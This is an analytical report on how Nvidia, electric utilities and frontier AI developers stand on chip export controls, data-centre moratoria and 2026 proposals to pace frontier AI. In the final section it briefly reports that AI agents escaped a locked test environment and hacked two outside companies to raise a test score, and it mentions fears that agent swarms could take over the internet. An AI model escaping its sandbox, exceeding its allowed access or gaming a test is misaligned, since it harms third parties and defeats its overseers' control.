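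A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would barely affect Nvidia's current sales, because Washington already doesn't allow Blackwell sales there. The act would mainly restrict the president. Nvidia got the H20 and H200 approved by persuading the Trump administration, without a vote in Congress. For at least 18 months, it would have to persuade Congress instead to sell Blackwell chips in China.

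This may be why Nvidia opposed a ban on sales it wasn't making. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions.

The MATCH Act is different because it could help Nvidia. If Chinese factories can't get better chipmaking machines, Huawei will find it harder to make chips that compete with Nvidia's. But the act could hurt ASML, which makes such machines and expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Suppliers at different stages of chip production can therefore have opposite interests in the same law. Negotiators softened the bill's rules on servicing machines that are already in China.

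Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed before congressional leaders could add them to the final text of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law.

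### Megaspeed and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a hearing on chip smuggling, where Huang testified.

Senators wanted to know whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had sent restricted chips to China. In the unofficial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Senator Chris Van Hollen described Megaspeed as an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. He said it grew rapidly after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, and cited Bloomberg's figure that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. That is a large sum for a young company, but only about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

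Huang said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with its shipping records, and found no evidence that any were missing. Such an inspection can show that chips were in place on the day of the visit, but not who was using them remotely. Huang acknowledged that Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. Nvidia had also put Megaspeed on its list of companies not to sell to. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked about this, Huang said that Megaspeed's ownership was not the reason, according to Decoding Fox News.

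Nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the law. A Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That is limited reassurance, because when Senator Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he replied, "Not that I recall" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

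According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Trump wrote during the hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important. The committee plans to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised vigorous oversight, Patience notes.

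Nvidia's shares reached a record $239.24 in October 2026, and ABC News reports that the company has since lost more than $2 trillion in market value. With about 24 billion shares, it was worth roughly $5.8 trillion at its peak, so it has lost more than a third of its value. The dollar loss is more than three times what Nvidia lost within a few hours on the day of the DeepSeek shock.

Nvidia's sales to China are now too small to explain a fall of this size in its share price. Investors may have worried that Huang would leave for good, or that the scandal would lead to stricter rules in South East Asia, where BIS introduced new licences in November. They may also have become more doubtful about AI spending in general. It isn't possible to tell these causes apart from the share price alone. Still, the inquiry gave Nvidia a strong reason to cooperate with the government, separate from any chip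 sales it would lose under a particular rule.

### What Nvidia now accepts and still resists

At the hearing, Huang said for the first time that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He acknowledged in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company can stop the smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee export controls.

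The statement also says that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, and Banks quickly noticed the similarity. He reminded Huang that Nvidia had lobbied hard against the act and asked whether he now supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Van Hollen asked why, if Americans should come first, Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies were asking for more. Huang answered that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. That is a reason to want foreign customers, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia served them during a shortage. Nvidia seems willing to accept American priority as a general aim while still wanting to decide for itself who gets each shipment.

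Huang presented Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as a way to track chips after the company's immediate customers resell them. But he warned that some customers and countries might not accept it, so he still seems to have doubts about requiring it everywhere, as the Chip Security Act might. Nvidia would probably prefer to choose which customers have to use it, so that it could exempt those who might otherwise buy from someone else.

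Huang was firmest about older chips. He told Senator Katie Britt that earlier generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permits the sales, and she called this "totally unacceptable". Banks went further in an interview after the hearing, from which PBS News took its headline, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). Huang was more careful in his written statement, where he said that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, that the government sets policy, and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

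Nvidia's concessions and its objections are both consistent with wanting to sell as many chips as possible. As long as it can sell every chip it makes, giving Americans the newest chips first costs it little. Older chips will be harder to sell at home once its biggest customers have moved on to the next generation, and a large foreign market would let it keep making them or sell its remaining stock. But the hearing is weak evidence of what Nvidia would do if it were free to choose, since Huang was under oath, in the middle of a scandal, and facing senators who were about to vote on Nvidia's exports.

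The senators are hostile to Nvidia, but they wouldn't necessarily support limits on AI development in the United States. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott describes a race with China and says "sitting this race out is not an option". Warren told the same hearing that Congress should rein in the unlimited development of AI. Both want tighter controls to keep chips from China, but a cap on American training runs would probably divide them, and Nvidia could then use Scott's argument about the race in its defence.

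## Electric utilities and restrictions on data centres

Many American towns and one state have restricted the construction of data centres, which directly affects the companies that supply their power. Nvidia loudly fought limits on chip exports, but electric utilities have mostly avoided a public fight over data centres, partly because many of them earn money in an unusual way.

### How a regulated utility makes a profit

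Investor-owned utilities serve about three quarters of American electricity customers. Each has a monopoly in its area, and in exchange a state commission sets its prices. The commission does this in a rate case, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) describe in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. The utility submits its planned spending for the next few years, and the commission decides which costs are reasonable and sets prices to cover them:

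allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the plants, power lines and other equipment that the utility owns. Operating costs include fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation, and the utility passes them on to customers without a markup. Its profit comes from the return on the rate base.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data centre. It borrows half at 5% and raises the other half from shareholders, and the commission allows a 10% return on equity. The permitted return in the first year is then 7.5%, or $75 million. Lenders get $25 million of this and shareholders get $50 million. If the equipment lasts 40 years, customers also repay $25 million of its cost each year, so they pay about $100 million in the first year before taxes and running costs. The shareholders' profit shrinks as the equipment depreciates,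 but it adds up to about $1 billion over the 40 years.

A regulated utility's profit hardly depends on how much electricity a data centre uses once it is connected. If the data centre ran half empty, the commission would normally raise prices at the next rate case so that the utility could still earn its return. Like a chipmaker, the utility needs new data centres for its profit to grow. But unlike a chipmaker, which earns nothing more from a chip after selling it, the utility earns a return on a new power line for decades.

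American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, raised its five-year investment plan from $54 billion to $72 billion in October 2025, citing demand from data centres and other large customers. Under the terms in the example, investing $72 billion would add $3.6 billion a year to profit, although depreciation of AEP's older equipment would offset part of that.

Shareholders could have invested their money elsewhere, so they gain only the profit above what they would have accepted. If they would have accepted a return of 8%, that gain is $10 million of the $50 million in the example. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that over the past three decades commissions have allowed returns one to five percentage points higher than shareholders needed. In the example, that would be worth $5 million to $25 million a year.

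### Do utilities build too much?

In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that a utility in this position will use more capital than it needs. For example, it might be able to serve a new data centre by building a power plant or by paying factories to use less electricity on the hottest afternoons. The payments would be an operating cost, which earns the utility no profit, so it would prefer the plant even if the plant cost customers more.

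Several studies in the 1970s found evidence of this bias, as *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) recounts, but the economist Paul Joskow and others later reviewed the evidence and considered it weak. Averch and Johnson's theory assumes that the regulator holds the utility to its permitted return at all times, but prices often stay the same for years between rate cases, and a utility that saves money in the meantime can keep it. Commissions also dislike approving price rises, even those the formula allows.

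Dunkle Werner and Jarvis have renewed support for the theory using data from four decades of rate cases. They found that when the permitted return on equity rose by one percentage point, utilities owned 3% to 4% more capital (2% to 4% in the 2026 version of their paper). The effect came mostly from local distribution networks, but data centres also need power plants and high-voltage lines. The researchers also point out that slow permits and other problems can cause utilities to build too little.

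The evidence that utilities overbuild for data centres is therefore thin. But utilities have an interest in new data centres even if they don't overbuild, because they earn the same return on a line that customers need as on a wasteful one.

### Merchant generators and the price of scarcity

Constellation, Vistra and Talen are merchant generators, so no commission guarantees them a return. In some regions they sell electricity and also capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM Interconnection runs the largest American market for both, and its grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

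PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it. Every plant selected in an area gets the same price, so a shortage raises the income of all of them. New Jersey's utility regulator investigated this market after recent price rises, and the prices below come from its report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026).

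| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Yearly income of a plant that sells 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $11 million |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $99 million |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $120 million |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $122 million |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $119 million |

A plant operating as it did in 2024/25 would earn over $100 million a year more than it did then, and nearly all of the increase would be scarcity rent. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction to data centres. He also attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to them.

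Much of this money is for data centres that don't exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the monitor found forecasts of unbuilt data centres had raised the price in an earlier auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones had raised it by only 4%. A limit on compute could therefore reduce a merchant generator's income by making planned data centres less likely, before any data centre used less power. This helps explain why Vistra and Constellation fell further than Nvidia in the DeepSeek shock.

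For now, though, merchant generators have some protection. The July 2026 auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard, according to PJM (2026), and the price was at its legal maximum. Demand would probably have to fall by several gigawatts before the price fell much. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) also lists a minimum price of $175. At that price, the plant in the table would earn $64 million, a little over half of what it earns now but six times its income in 2024/25. The maximum and minimum cover only four auctions, the last of which is scheduled for December 2026.

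High prices would normally attract competitors, but new plants and upgrades made up only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in July. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, a shortage of equipment and doubts about how many data centres will be built. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while a gas plant takes decades to pay for itself.

Merchant generators gain from this shortage and could lose when governments try to end it. In August 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a special auction for additional supply (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Bowring wants to go further by taking data centres out of the main auction and requiring them to arrange their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. If that removed the $6.3 billion from the main auction, owners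 of existing plants would lose a large part of their extra income even if every planned data centre opened.

Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors in May 2025 that he thought forecasts of data-centre demand were too high. High forecasts enrich Constellation, but he may have questioned them because they also encourage states to support new plants that would compete with the company's own.

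Regulated utilities and merchant generators have also fought each other over data centres. In 2024, Talen, a merchant generator, wanted to supply more power directly to an Amazon data centre beside its nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. AEP and Exelon, which own regulated utilities, objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying for it, and could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon signed a new contract for up to 1,920 megawatts. The power will be delivered over the grid, which suits the companies that own the lines.

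### Who pays if the data centre never arrives

Developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site, so many of the data centres in utilities' forecasts will never open. A utility that builds for a data centre that never opens still has to recover its costs. In October 2025, Maryland's official advocate for utility customers warned PJM of "extraordinary risks to existing customers" from what it called a data-centre land rush (Maryland Office of People’s Counsel, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*).

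Many states have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for customers that need a lot of power. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved one for AEP Ohio. A new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power it requested, even if it uses less. Virginia's regulators approved similar terms for Dominion that November, with 14-year contracts.

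Suppose the $1 billion of lines in the earlier example serves one data centre, which never opens. Under ordinary rules, other customers would pay the $100 million due in the first year, unless the commission found the utility careless and made its shareholders bear the loss. If the data centre's contract required an 85% minimum payment, its owner would owe $85 million and other customers $15 million. When the contract ended after 12 years, $700 million of the original cost would still be in the rate base, and somebody else would have to pay for it.

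The Ohio tariff also showed that much of the demand was speculative. After it took effect, developers' requests to AEP fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all opposed AEP's terms.

Similar proposals have spread quickly. An early 2026 list by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, includes a separate customer class for large data centres in Delaware, contract terms for large users in Alaska, and agreements by ComEd, Chicago's utility, to protect other customers from large users' costs.

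Under these tariffs, if a limit on compute left racks idle, the data centre's owner would still owe the minimum payment, so the utility would lose little until the contract ended. The tariffs therefore give utilities less reason to oppose such a limit and give cloud providers more reason to oppose it.

### Moratoria and bills

Local governments were the first to restrict data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year in August 2025, and dozens of other towns and counties have passed similar pauses. They mostly want time to study the effects and write better rules, according to *More states are considering putting a pause on data centers* (Royal, 2026). In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion (AI Policy Bulletin, 2026). That figure overstates the loss of computing capacity, because a delayed project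 may still go ahead and a blocked one may be built elsewhere.

According to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026), lawmakers in 15 states had proposed moratoria on data centres by July 2026, but only those in Maine and New York had sent one to the governor, and neither governor had signed it. New York's bill would have frozen permits for 12 months. Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on 14 July that paused the construction of very large data centres for a year, the first statewide pause in the country.

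The argument over data centres in New York continued after Hochul's order. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) describes a proposal to make large data centres get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, which could affect existing sites as well as new ones. In early December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, and environmental groups and many upstate residents wanted her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

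Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. Unlike most local pauses, it is explicitly about AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill uses the halt in construction as leverage to get such a law passed, and how long it would slow the growth of compute depends on how long Congress takes.

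The bill had little chance of passing when Sanders introduced it. It gained an important supporter in June, when Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a federal moratorium. But the committee left the idea out of its work on data centres that summer (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Josh Gottheimer, another New Jersey Democrat, objected that a pause would hand AI to China.

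CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that doesn't grow, wants more than a pause. In November 2026, it promoted a Limits to AI Act, which it says would meaningfully limit the threats AI poses to people and nature. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents the act as a response both to AI agents that have escaped their limits and to data centres' pollution and use of electricity and water. Addressing both problems could attract people who care about only one of them, but it could also make the act harder to satisfy, since a data centre that runs entirely on clean power could still train a dangerous model.

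Members of Congress find it much easier to agree on who should pay for data centres' electricity. In September 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres bear the cost of their electricity, but not to impose it. However, the Senate blocked legislation with the same aim (KSL, *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*).

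### Who lobbied, and what the utilities said

Environmental groups have led the campaign for moratoria on data centres. In December 2025, more than 230 of them, including Food & Water Watch and Greenpeace, asked Congress for a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch (2026) argues that data centres raise electricity prices and keep old coal plants running, but it also cites warnings from AI executives about the technology itself.

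The data-centre industry has led the opposition. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. The industry has also resisted some milder measures. The Ratepayer Protection Act passed its House committee unanimously in July, but the industry objected to late changes (Davidson 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*).

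The utilities' trade body, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), has been more conciliatory. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to buy, bring or build the power their data centres need. EEI welcomed the pledge, saying data centres would pay their fair share and help lower costs for families (Edison Electric Institute, 2026, *America's Electric Companies Partner to Protect Local Families & Small Businesses*). When President Trump expanded the pledge in July, EEI's chief executive, Drew Maloney, said that connecting data centres responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities" (quoted in White House, 2026, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*).

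Utilities want data centres to connect, so they have good reason to dislike moratoria. But EEI's emphasis on protecting other customers also aligns it with some of the industry's critics. A rule that makes data centres pay for their own lines costs a utility nothing, because it earns the same return whoever pays. The pledge's section on building power plants appeals less to utilities that own plants, since a plant that Google owns isn't in their rate base.

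Georgia Power has made the most specific claim that data centres are good for households. In 2025, it said that revenue from large customers would eventually mean a typical household pays at least $8.50 a month less than it would otherwise pay. This could be true, because if a data centre adds $100 million a year to the cost of running the grid and pays $110 million, other customers are $10 million better off. But the saving disappears if the data centre isn't built or if the utility has underestimated its costs.

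Utilities themselves have sometimes limited data centres. In March 2023, AEP stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio because its lines there couldn't carry much more power, and the pause lasted more than two years. AEP was eager to build for data centres, but it wanted regulators to settle who would bear the risk before it did.

### Bills, regulators and reliability

Household bills are the main reason for utilities to be cautious. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of PJM's capacity prices. Anger about power prices helped Democrats win elections that year in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia, according to Fortune (2026). Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates Georgia Power.

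A utility can lose a lot of money by angering its commission. If its rate base is $20 billion, half of it equity, cutting its permitted return on equity by half a percentage point would cost shareholders $50 million a year. That would cancel the first-year profit from the $1 billion investment in the earlier example. A utility that campaigned against a popular moratorium might therefore end up worse off even if it kept its new customers.

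Utilities may also oppose rapid growth when it threatens reliability, since customers tend to blame them for blackouts whatever the cause. PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030, and its last two capacity auctions were the first to leave the whole region short of supply. PJM has proposed letting large data centres connect sooner if they agree to use less power from the grid when supplies are tight. Some of these data centres could do slightly less computing unless they had their own generators, but utilities could connect more data centres overall.

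A moratorium hurts a local utility more than it hurts most of the companies that would use the data centre. If New York's pause sends a project to Pennsylvania, Nvidia sells the same chips and the cloud provider loses some time. The New York utility can't follow the customer, so it loses the whole investment to a Pennsylvania utility. Utilities elsewhere therefore have little reason to help fight a local ban, though a national one would affect them all.

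The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July 2026 that opposition and moratoria could weaken the credit of data-centre projects by making their growth less predictable. If this raised borrowing costs, it could slow construction even in places without a ban.

No utility or merchant generator appears to have taken a public position on limits to AI training, so their likely views can only be inferred from how they earn money and what they have said about data centres. A regulated utility would probably care about such a limit only if it led developers to cancel data centres in its area. If data centres switched their chips from training models to serving customers, the utility would lose nothing. Merchant generators would have more reason to worry, because their income depends on the market's expectations of demand, which could fall as soon as a government announced the limit.

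## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, leaders of several frontier developers called for AI progress to slow down, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly disagreed. This episode is the closest yet to a direct test of whether companies that sell compute and companies that build frontier models want different things, because both were responding to the same proposals.

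### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In early June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide how fast AI advances and that democratic governments should set the rules.

The question became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast AI development, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

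A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They warn that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter's wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

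The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the developer Safe Superintelligence. Senior executives signed as well as ordinary staff (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some signatories worked for Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell compute (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026).

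The letter is weak evidence of what any company wants. Employees signed as individuals, and they asked for the ability to slow AI down if necessary, which would cost a supplier nothing for now. OpenAI supported the effort as a company, but in a statement quoted by thezvi it said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

On 5 August, the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could already make the country's AI developers slow down with almost no setup time, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Under one of its options, developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

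### What the developers asked for

On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)). A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the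 danger if developers spent it on safety.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination could be legally difficult.
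3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was asking for much less than a pause.

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, also reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Nvidia therefore faced a call to restrict its sales as well as the call to slow down.

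Amodei originally suggested that governments could limit progress either by restricting the compute that developers use for capabilities research or by blocking models that reach a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. By 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he preferred blocking models because this would reward developers for making them safer. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains the change in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) and points out that it matters for Nvidia, since a capability threshold doesn't directly reduce demand for chips.

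Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Both the 60-to-90-day and 14-day waiting periods are far shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months.

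On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that their essay gives the government no role in enforcing the limits, which is surprising given what OpenAI said in June.

None of these statements included a proposal to cap the world's total compute. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that developers should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Stopping that work would not necessarily leave chips idle.

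### Trump's rejection and Huang's replies

President Trump rejected the idea the same weekend that Amodei's first essay appeared. He said that America had to stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*) and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Developers could still take one of Amodei's three steps, letting evaluators in, without Trump's help, but the other two depended on the government. Hsiao adds that Amodei conceded that the United States and China might never agree on a limit they could verify.

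Huang publicly opposed a slowdown around 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. By 14 September, he had suggested that the alarm about AI cyberattacks also served as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was more conciliatory at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, where he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The headline of Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, dates the remark to August, but the article says he made it at the event where Trump telephoned him on stage. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees*, published on 15 September, describes that call as part of the debate that followed Amodei's essay, so Huang almost certainly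 spoke between 12 and 15 September.

The two articles also interpret the call differently. Trump said that fear of AI was a hoax, and Dina stresses that Huang didn't use that word himself. PC Gamer takes Huang's reply, "you saw through all of that", as agreement. It also quotes him as saying, about a slowdown, that Nvidia was "not going to let that happen".

Huang also said that developers didn't need a new exemption from antitrust law, which normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, CBS News released part of an interview in which it asked him about slowing down and about competition with China. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he replied, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen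 Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) presents his answer as a response to the industry leaders who wanted to pull back. He also said there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030.

Huang made the two remarks less than a week apart, according to the corrected dates, though Dina sees them as a reversal over several weeks. They are easier to reconcile than they look. Huang seems to think that a company worried about its own models should slow down and that everyone else should carry on. A company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to slow down by itself.

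This view also suits Nvidia. If one developer stops training, its competitors will buy the chips and Nvidia's sales will hardly change, whereas if all the developers slow down together, Nvidia has to find other customers for any chips they no longer want. But many people with no commercial stake also prefer competition to agreements between competitors, so the benefit to Nvidia doesn't prove that Huang held the view for that reason.

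### Where six companies stood

| Company | Position of its leader in September 2026 | Main income from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed pacing | Sells the use of its models |
| OpenAI | Altman supported pacing | Sells the use of its models |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported pacing | Rents out computing and sells the use of its models |
| Microsoft | Nadella supported pacing, according to Parekh | Rents out computing and owns part of OpenAI |
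| SpaceX | Musk supported pacing | Rents out data centres and sells the use of its models |
| Nvidia | Huang opposed pacing | Sells chips |

Nvidia, which mainly sells hardware, opposed the slowdown, while the companies that mainly sell models asked for it. Google and Microsoft, which do both, sided with the model builders. This roughly fits the volume argument, since Google and Microsoft depend much less on AI volume than Nvidia does.

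SpaceX fits less well. It rents an entire data centre to Anthropic, so it could eventually lose a great deal of rent if a slowdown reduced Anthropic's need for compute. Musk may have assumed that Anthropic would keep paying. He may also have wanted time for his own models to catch up, or have agreed with Amodei about the risk.

These positions are also much less specific than they appear in a table. Parekh's one-line summary, that Nadella said yes, doesn't show whether Microsoft would accept a law limiting training, let alone one limiting data centres. Nobody has said how many chips "pacing" involves, which makes it easy to support in general.

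Amazon employees signed the July letter, but that doesn't commit the company. Oracle would be a useful addition to the comparison because it rents out computing on a huge scale, has large debts and doesn't build frontier models.

### Why Nvidia and the developers disagreed

Huang and Amodei may sincerely disagree about the risk. Whatever they sell, someone who thinks AI agents might take over the internet within a year should want to slow down, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible should not. Huang had publicly disagreed with Amodei's warnings since at least June 2025, well before this debate. But Nvidia was already selling enormous numbers of AI chips then, so his consistency doesn't show whether his position comes from his beliefs or his commercial interests, and it is easy to believe that one's own product is safe.

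Huang also had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump, because Nvidia had repeatedly needed the administration's permission to sell chips to China. Agreeing with the president on stage had no downside for the company. This can't fully explain Huang's dissent, because he dissented before Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, although Trump's enthusiasm for AI was already well known. Google and Microsoft also need the government's goodwill, and their leaders supported pacing anyway.

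Relations with Washington could have influenced Anthropic too. In June, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh. A company in that position might prefer predictable rules to sudden orders. In his second essay, Amodei asked that the government have to follow a defined process before blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

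The dispute over China makes Huang's motives even harder to identify. Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei had disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China and Anthropic wanted the government to prevent that, so Huang had a commercial reason to undermine Anthropic's credibility on safety even if he didn't care how fast American developers trained their models.

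Developers could also profit from a slowdown, and several critics thought this was the real purpose. Suppose two equally successful developers each spend $10 billion a year on compute for research. If only one cuts this by $4 billion, it falls behind and loses $6 billion of profit from customers, leaving it $2 billion worse off, so neither will cut alone. If both cut by $4 billion, neither falls behind and each is $4 billion richer. Their suppliers lose $8 billion of revenue unless someone else buys the compute.

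An agreement like this would be a buyers' cartel, and suppliers would object to it for the same reason farmers object when supermarkets agree to buy less. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which reassures investors but is also close to what a cartel would offer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

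Others thought Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Altman's support is hard to explain this way, because Karpf describes OpenAI as the company that Anthropic was beating. An agreement to slow down would still save a trailing developer money, but it would also make it harder for that developer to catch up.

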